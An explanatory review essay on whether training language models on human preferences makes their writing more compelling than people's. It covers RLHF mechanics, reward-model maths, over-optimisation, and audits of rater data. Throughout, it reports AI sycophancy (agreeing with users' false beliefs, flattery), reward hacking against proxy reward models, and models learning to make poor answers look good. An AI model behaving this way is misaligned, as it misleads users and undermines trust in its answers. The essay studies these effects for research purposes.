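# Does training on human preferences make AI text more compelling than human writing?

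## The claim, and how training on human preferences works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the best one, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers of that sort. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF for the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. RLHF is one kind of preference training, which covers any method that adjusts a model using judgements of which of two or more outputs is best.

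Training on human preferences rewards a model for producing text that readers pick, so it seems likely to produce text that readers like. The strong form of the claim is that chatbots trained this way write more compelling text than people do, and that preference training is the reason. Comparing the trained model's text with human writing tests the first part of the claim. To test whether preference training is the reason, researchers need to compare the same model's text before and after that training, with everything else held fixed.

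Preference training might greatly improve a model's writing and still leave it less compelling than a good columnist's. A model might also outperform most human writers because of what it learned from trillions of words of ordinary text, with preference training adding little or even making its writing worse. Most studies either compare models with and without preference training or compare a model with human writers, but not both. An experiment that compares ChatGPT with human authors can show whose writing is more compelling, but not which stage of ChatGPT's training is responsible.

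### What "compelling" can mean

"Compelling" covers at least three outcomes, which researchers measure in different ways. Readers *prefer* a text if they choose it over another or rate it higher. A text is *engaging* if it holds attention, which researchers measure by asking readers how absorbed they were or by tracking behavior such as messages sent, clicks and return visits. A text is *persuasive* if it changes a reader's attitude or action, which researchers measure by comparing readers before and after reading, or with a control group that read something else. A fourth measure is how well editors, novelists or writing teachers think a text is written. It should be treated separately because experts and ordinary readers can disagree about the same text.

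Lambert illustrates format with two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a dark, quiet bedroom. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a note about seeing a clinician. Someone shown both side by side might choose the long one because it looks more thorough. The same person, reading only the long one on a phone, might give up at the second list. The short answer could easily be the one that gets them to skip the evening coffee. An editor might find the short answer bland and the long one overformatted. Nobody has run this test, but all of these could be true at once, and a study that collected only the side-by-side choice would report a clear win for the long answer.

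### From pretrained model to assistant

To make an assistant, a developer first pretrains a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from pretraining, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output begins with George W. Bush but moves on to an Arizona senator, a deadline in an online-gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, much like text scraped from old web pages. The output of Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on top of Llama, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then ends. The difference shows the effect of everything done after pretraining, called post-training, of which preference training is one part.

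The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example questions with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. After this stage the model can respond to questions, but it has not yet been trained on judgements of which answers are better.

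Those judgements come from raters, also called annotators or labellers, who rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Their rankings depend partly on the instructions they are given. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for a summary some criteria may favour concision and others detail. Raters also often disagree with each other. Lodoen and Orchard cite agreement rates of 76% among annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreement, and 63% among Anthropic's. If several people have ranked the same output, the developer has to combine their rankings, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step in its outline of the method. The combined ranking is closer to an average taste than to any one reader's.

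Training generates far too many answers for raters to read, so the developer trains a second language model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters would choose. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained answers a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times without anyone reading the answers. Because the score is only a prediction of what people would like, the developer normally adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Optimising too hard for the score leads to over-optimisation, where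 the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers declines.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, is one of two alternatives that come up often in the research. It drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler and needs less infrastructure, and from late 2023 it spread quickly among developers of openly released models. For most purposes here it counts as the same kind of training, since it uses the same kind of judgement.

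Best-of-N does not change the assistant's parameters. The system draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Researchers like this method because they can see which kinds of answers a reward model scores highly without having to train the assistant again. Rejection sampling, a related method, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers.

### Lambert's account: a change of style

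Supervised fine-tuning already produces a working assistant, and Lambert says preference training mostly adds style, along with a smaller gain in capability. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the form of an answer by correcting it one token at a time towards a given text. Preference training uses judgements of whole answers, bad ones as well as good, so the model also learns what to avoid. Lambert thinks this is how models pick up warmth, tone and layout, which people recognise when they see them but can't write down as rules.

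Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, from Tülu 3 70B before and after DPO. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model writes four plain paragraphs. After DPO, it writes a short introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, bulleted applications, numbered challenges and a closing paragraph. The second answer contains much the same information but is a good deal longer, even though this version of DPO included a control on length. This single example illustrates the kind of change Lambert has in mind, but it cannot show how large the change is on average or whether readers are better off.

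He attributes the extra length to raters' preferences. On Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous answers from different models, the average user tends to prefer longer and more complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy on a quick read. A model trained to match the average rater's preferences learns to write longer answers.

Lambert objects strongly to the phrase "just style". He argues that presentation affects how people take in information, and that a well-told version of familiar material can become a bestseller. He is hardly a neutral observer, having trained many models on human preferences at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. But he also says that plenty of models scored well on automated chat tests by being chatty and then found few users, and he quotes an early report from Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO raised human preference scores while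 lowering benchmark results.

### What can serve as the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a numerical score, which does not have to come from a paid rater. The choice of score largely determines which of the four yardsticks the training improves.

Paid raters' choices are the classic training signal. They measure preference only in a narrow sense, which is how good an answer looks compared with the alternatives to someone who is following written instructions and who usually did not ask the question and will not be affected by the answer.

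A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has the advantage of coming from the person who asked the question. But only some users click, and those who do may be rewarding responses that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published afterward, acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

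Retention and clicks measure engagement through behaviour. A developer could use them directly as a reward in training, or use them to choose between finished models. OpenAI describes something like the second. Before a release, a small share of users try the candidate model, and the company looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Using these figures to choose which model to release affects model behaviour much less than training on them, though over many releases it may shift models in the same direction.

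An AI judge is a language model that replaces the human rater, often working from a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge scores an answer on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. This is cheap, and anyone can inspect the criteria. But whoever writes the rubric decides what good writing is, and the model being trained can learn to meet the criteria without having the quality they were meant to capture.

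Models can also be trained on whether their answers are correct, which doesn't depend on human taste. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs its code to see whether it works. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) gives the example of R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which received rewards only for correct answers and the right output format. Its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a model can find ways to get high scores from a reward model without doing the task better. Correctness rewards are of little use for prose, because no answer key shows whether an essay grips its reader.

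Current assistants are trained on a mix of these signals. OpenAI says it runs reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources", which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour and liked by users. It says the relative weights of these signals shape the result. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, describes a blend of fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges. One stated aim is to make conversation more natural and engaging. The report describes the trained reward models as efficient but easy to game and the judges as harder to game but noisier, which is why the training combines them.

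Human preferences are still part of the training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" among other tasks, and that its post-training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Neither document gives the share of training that relies on human choices. So a commercial model's style cannot be attributed to RLHF alone, and outsiders have no good way to work out how much of it comes from RLHF.

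The answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning often come from other models. OpenAI says that its examples come from "humans or existing models", and Lambert describes Tülu 3's roughly one million examples as mostly synthetic, drawn from models such as GPT-4o. A model that imitates GPT-4o can pick up habits that GPT-4o learned from preference training, without going through that training itself. Even a careful experiment that compares a model before and after preference training may therefore understate the training's effect if the model had already learned from such answers.

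### Four positions

The strong claim is that preference training makes AI text more compelling than human writing. Lodoen and Orchard come closest to defending it, arguing that RLHF "enhances the persuasive capacity of LLMs" (large language models). Their paper is a rhetorical analysis without an experiment, and it focuses less on wording than on persuasion through the rules of an interaction, such as asking a chatbot instead of sifting through search results. They suggest that companion chatbots, which never get tired or bored, can offer more engagement than most people can, but say they could not confirm that such products use RLHF, beyond one company's announced plan to do so.

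A more sceptical view is that preference training mainly teaches models to please raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, responses after RLHF also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

Others think this training flattens prose, so skilled writers stay ahead. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that raters, who tend to be educated and technical, reward tidy structure, and that RLHF therefore selects for a "markdown voice" of headings, lists and bold type. *GLM-5* makes a similar complaint, warning that optimising on model-written text alone drifts towards verbose, formulaic patterns that lack the nuance of skilled human writing. Its developers add answers by human experts as a remedy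 and do not blame human preference data as such.

The last position attributes persuasion to information and the model's general capability, and little of it to preference training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links the AI's advantage to the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation, and finds that the number of accurate claims predicts persuasion less well than the total number. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also ties persuasion to the density of information, across 91,000 conversations. But it only partly supports this position, because it found gains from post-training as well as from larger models, and the post-training that made models more persuasive tended to make them more informative too.

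## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

The standard objective in preference training has an exact solution, so anyone who knows what raters reward can calculate which traits will become more common in the model's writing, and by how much. This answers part of the dispute between sceptics, who hold that preference training teaches a model to please raters, and defenders, who hold that it teaches better writing.

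### From choices to scores

The usual model of a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, its reward, and treats the choice between two answers as a weighted coin toss that depends only on the gap between their scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each one half the time. If answer A's reward is half a point higher, they choose it 62% of the time. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. To build a reward model, the developer starts with the raters' actual choices and looks for the rewards that make those choices most probable.

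The model predicts choices only from the gap between two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The model also assumes that preferences add up, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Real raters can break this rule, for example by judging one pair on tone and the next on length, and then no set of scores fits their choices exactly.

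Training then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved. For each output the trained model produces, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, and average over outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets the pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs against reward. (Some papers use β for the size of the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.)

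If training could reach any distribution of outputs whatever, the best one would be

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. DPO aims at the same solution. The formula only reweights what is already there. An output that the starting model would never write has probability zero and stays at zero.

### A worked example

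Suppose a starting model opens 20% of its answers with flattery such as "what a great question", and a flattering opening scores 1 reward point higher than a plain one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then pick the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer 73% of the time. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 4. At β = 1, the exponential weight multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, giving 2.72 to 4, so 40% of answers open with flattery. At β = 2, it multiplies the starting odds by 7.39, and the share rises to 65%.

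When β is 1, the penalty stops the share at 40%. Leaving the model alone gives an average of 0.20 points from flattery, with no penalty. Moving to 40% gives 0.40 points, and the penalty subtracts 0.11, for a net of about 0.30. Moving to 65% would give 0.65 points, but the penalty would subtract 0.47, for a lower net than leaving the model alone.

A second trait, accuracy, is independent of flattery. Half of the starting model's answers are accurate, and an accurate answer earns half a point. The share of accurate answers rises to 62% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 2. The table adds two more traits and a column for best-of-N with four draws.

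| Trait | Start | β = 1 | β = 2 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering opening, earns 1 point | 20% | 40% | 65% | 59% |
| Accuracy, earns 0.5 points | 50% | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Exclamation marks, earn nothing, in half of flattering answers and a tenth of the rest | 18% | 26% | 36% | 34% |
| Flattering opening, if it starts out rare | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 3.9% |

One run of preference training can both improve writing and make it more ingratiating, at rates that depend on what raters reward. In this example, accuracy and flattery both increase, but flattery increases more because raters reward it twice as much.

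Training can also exaggerate raters' tastes. If raters prefer accurate answers 62% of the time, training at β = 2 produces a model that is accurate 73% of the time, and higher pressure would push the figure towards 100%. Training exaggerates a mild taste for bullet points in the same way. Exclamation marks become more common even though no rater cares about them, because they appear alongside flattery. A rare trait barely spreads at first, even when raters like it a lot.

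### Which traits spread

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this arithmetic. For any trait of an answer, they show that training to the exact solution changes its frequency by

covariance(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's outputs. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, under the starting model, with the exponential weight. For the flattering opening the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (e − 1), or 0.275, and Z is 1.34. Dividing gives 0.205, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

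Rare traits grow slowly at first because the product, here 0.2 × 0.8, is close to zero when a model almost never shows a trait. It is also close to zero when the model almost always shows the trait, and it is largest when the model shows it half the time. Shapira and colleagues draw the mildly reassuring conclusion that, on factual questions, a model that gives the right answer whatever the user believes has little room to become more agreeable.

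Because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward, a few outstanding answers can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of training. For example, suppose every answer that agrees with the user earns 1 point, while nine in ten answers that correct the user earn 0 and the tenth, a brilliant one, earns 3. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 55% at β = 0.5 but falls to 15% at β = 2, where the brilliant corrections carry most of the weight. Comparing the two groups' average rewards is therefore enough to predict the direction of change when β is small, but when β is large, the direction depends on the highest-scoring answers in each group.

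Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. The change in a trait's frequency equals

N × covariance(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, only outputs near the top keep any weight. In the worked example a flattering answer always outscores a plain one, so a plain answer gets through only if all four draws are plain. The chance of that is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%, which leaves 59% for flattery. This result holds exactly for best-of-N as systems actually run it, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates the solution behind the first theorem.

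### When raters' choices favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues try to explain sycophancy, which they define narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favour either kind. For each such pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, then average across pairs. If the average is positive, the learned reward is higher for agreement, and weak optimisation makes sycophancy more common. This holds exactly if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices. Otherwise, the conclusion is safe only if the average exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

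The share of comparisons that agreement wins is not enough to predict whether the reward model will favour it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair that answer is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model learns to favour correction.

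The bias need not favour one side of a debate. Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user on gun control, whether the user is for or against it, and balancing the data across the two camps would not help. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since people tend to like answers that match their own mistakes. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a user is a riskier signal than a paid rater's choice.

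To see how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy, they took factual questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Other prompts challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, so using a larger one, up to about 7 billion parameters, did not fix the problem.

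Next, they split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and ran best-of-N with a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. They also found that one openly released model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The 30–40% figure means that the reward favoured the correction on most of these prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, likewise interprets the work as showing that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparisons. The figure is also uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer and more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the measured preference for sycophantic answers could be a preference for their style.

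Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, and prove that the resulting policy stays closer to the ordinary RLHF solution than any other policy that meets this condition. In the worked example, the penalty on flattery would be 1 point, which would keep flattery at 20% and still let accuracy rise to 62%. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects agreement, and the model may learn during training to exploit the program's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a claim mildly enough to be classified as neutral. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

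### Recognising a better text without being able to write it

The usual argument that a model could come to write better than people starts from the difference between imitating and judging. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so by that standard it can do no better than match them. Preference training can take it further, because as long as raters can tell which of two texts is better, training pushes the model towards the better one, even if no rater could have written either.

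*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. One of its analogies is a computer science problem in which finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. According to the agenda, following human demonstrations does not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance, because the person demonstrating must already know how to do the task nearly perfectly.

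Meta's developers applied the argument to writing in *Llama 2* (2023), their report on the model of that name. Their annotators varied widely in writing skill, and a model that imitates them all learns their bad answers too and can write no better than the best of them. The developers argue that comparisons avoid both problems, because raters agree more readily about which answer is worse than about how to write a good one, and people can criticise art that they could not make. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the point and adds that comparing answers is much easier than writing demonstrations.

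Meta's team went further and conjectured that RLHF fundamentally drives the "superior writing abilities" of language models. They cite studies in which models surpassed human annotators on certain tasks, but those studies don't show how much RLHF contributed. Even without RLHF, a model that faithfully imitated excellent writers would write better than most people.

Choosing the best of several answers can improve a model's output without anyone writing a better one. If the quality of the model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve and the judge is perfect, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. Selection can therefore find texts that the starting model writes only once in thousands of attempts, but each further step up takes many more attempts than the last.

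The argument is weakest where judging is hard. The 2018 agenda's example is a fantasy novel, which someone would have to read and evaluate in full before rewarding the model, a slow and expensive process. Its proposed solution is to give the reader AI assistants that summarise the plot, trace the characters' development and assess the flow of the prose. A rater can compare two short replies without such help, so preference training should have its best chance of surpassing human writers on short texts whose merits show on a first reading. It should do worse on texts whose merits take longer to see, and it can fail outright if a model learns to make poor answers look good, as some experiments have found.

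### Over-optimisation

In practice no developer has a perfect judge, and the reward model is only a proxy for one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against such a proxy. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices, and optimised a language model against these proxies while tracking the gold reward.

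At first the gold reward rose with the proxy's score. Then it levelled off and fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two simple curves described the gold reward:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a is the initial benefit of optimising and b is the damage that builds up with distance. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so a system optimised to twice the peak distance loses everything it had gained. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using best-of-N runs with N up to 1,000, and it then fit a run with N up to 60,000.

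Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping the training early. It did not increase the gold reward reached at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

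Well-behaved random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold reward. Optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but the true reward would still rise. A decline requires a worse kind of error, such as one that grows in the unusual texts towards which optimisation drives the model. In the worked example, a reward model may correctly score a little warmth above none, but keep raising the score for more warmth long after readers have had enough.

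Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's choices used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. A high proxy score does not guarantee a high gold score either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-N test with N up to 405. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores of the three, but the gold model scored those picks lowest.

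Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the limit changes with the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

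They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and the pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm did about as well. Returns diminish steeply with either formula. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of their logarithm only from 2.5 to 3.6. A developer who hopes to keep improving on human writing by collecting more ratings of the same kind would need many more of them for each improvement than for the one before.

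Both teams used a model in place of human raters, so the curves show how one model's judgement departs from another's. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training a policy, and they list human preferences and actual training as next steps.

### Where human writing sits on the scale

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. Real training has neither, and they accept that over-optimisation could change the effects they predict. Their theorem is safest to use for predicting the direction of an effect when optimisation pressure is moderate. The percentages in the worked example were calculated from invented rewards, so they are not forecasts for any product.

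A larger gap in the comparison with human writers is that the formulas contain no human text. Rewards have no fixed zero, and if raters compare only a model's own answers, the scores don't show how those answers compare with a person's. Suppose a competent columnist's answer is one standard deviation above the starting model's average. The best of four model answers, chosen by a good judge, would match it on average. If the columnist's answer were four standard deviations above, the best of 10,000 would still fall slightly short on average. The formulas don't determine this distance, which probably differs between instructions for descaling a kettle and a eulogy.

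## What raters and users reward

The covariance theorem implies that a trait spreads during training if it tends to come with high reward. Whether preference training improves a model's writing or only makes it more pleasing therefore depends on what people reward. Researchers who audited existing comparisons found that raters reward accuracy and useful information, but also agreement, length and a confident tone. The balance varies a good deal with who is rating and what they are rating.

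### Agreement as a predictor of preference

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic, is the best-known early attempt to measure what raters reward. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, empathy and how engaging they were. They then fitted a regression that predicts the crowdworker's choice from these traits and estimates the effect of each trait with the others held fixed. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

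Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a preferred answer. The effect was modest, since no single trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. In some checks that left out parts of the data or individual traits, an authoritative tone predicted choices better than agreement with the user did.

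The agreement trait includes more than flattery. An answer that suggests a lentil stew to a vegetarian matches the user's preferences, and an answer that confirms a correct belief matches the user's beliefs. Holding truthfulness fixed removes part of this problem, as far as GPT-4 could judge what was true, but the regression still gives one average effect for welcome and harmful agreement.

Sharma and colleagues next optimised answers against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They measured whether the assistant praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, whether its answers shifted towards a guess the user had offered, and whether it repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, reduced the last two, but reinforcement learning increased the biased praise and the repeated mistakes.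 Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

They also scored answers with the same reward model after adding a request for truthful answers to each conversation. Best-of-N sampling with these scores gave consistently less sycophantic answers than with the original scores. So even where the original reward model reduced sycophancy, it still scored some agreeable answers above more truthful ones.

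Another test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that reading in the dark makes you go blind. For each one, the team generated 4,096 answers that endorsed it and kept the one with the highest reward. The Claude 2 reward model scored this false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the false answer's advantage over the bare correction may therefore have come from its greater detail.

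Crowdworkers who compared the falsehoods with the explained corrections also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes are better evidence that good writing can hide an error than that people like hearing their own views repeated.

### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

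Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate the two kinds of agreement that the earlier regression combined. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded instances:

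- 18,060 from HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers wrote messages to a model and judged its replies.
- 12,759 from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts.
- 10,964 from Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The researchers split these choices into 32,891 pairs.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, sorted each claim into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

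This gap was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, at 40%, 52% and 70% of pairs. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If nothing else differed, training at β = 2 would raise the share of more agreeable answers from 50% to 67%.

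The table shows how the gap, in percentage points, changes with the kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a figure only where they had more than 100 comparisons.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
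| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's self-image | – | – | −7.7 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the gap is more than 14 points for valid claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. Much of the preference for agreement in their regression may therefore have been a preference for answers that were right to agree. This narrows their conclusion. Preference data can still teach sycophancy, but raters do not generally reward agreement with mistaken users. A cruder count supports this reading. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, and in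 Community Alignment the two were about equally likely to do so.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF well but Chatbot Arena badly, because the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena. Users there who describe a quarrel and badly misjudge who was right tend to vote for the answer that takes their side. If the Chatbot Arena gap rests on little more than 100 comparisons, sampling error could move it by about 13 points in either direction, but it would still be well above the −2.3 in Community Alignment.

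Chatbot Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers both judged answers to their own prompts, but the voters volunteered, while the crowdworkers were paid. The voters may therefore have cared more about being told they were right. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3 versus 7.8 points), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5).

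To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 prompts with answers, and it matched their majority label on 92%. Five experts agreed on labels for 99 further examples, and the grader matched their yes-or-no judgements on 93%. Two other grading models also found a positive gap in each dataset, with Community Alignment's again the smallest. These checks suggest that the grader handles clear cases of sycophancy well. They are weaker evidence that the seven-step scale behind the gap is accurate, or that a language model can tell an invalid moral claim from a contested one.

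The team worked at Meta, which trains its own assistants and has an interest in whether its training data are to blame. Several of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. Their recommendation to collect preferences from more representative groups follows from the results, but researchers without a stake in the dataset should repeat the comparison. The audit also covers only the labels. The team trained no model on the human choices, and their one training experiment used rubrics written by AI.

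### Advice about personal conflicts

Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that people especially like an AI to agree with them when they describe their own conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

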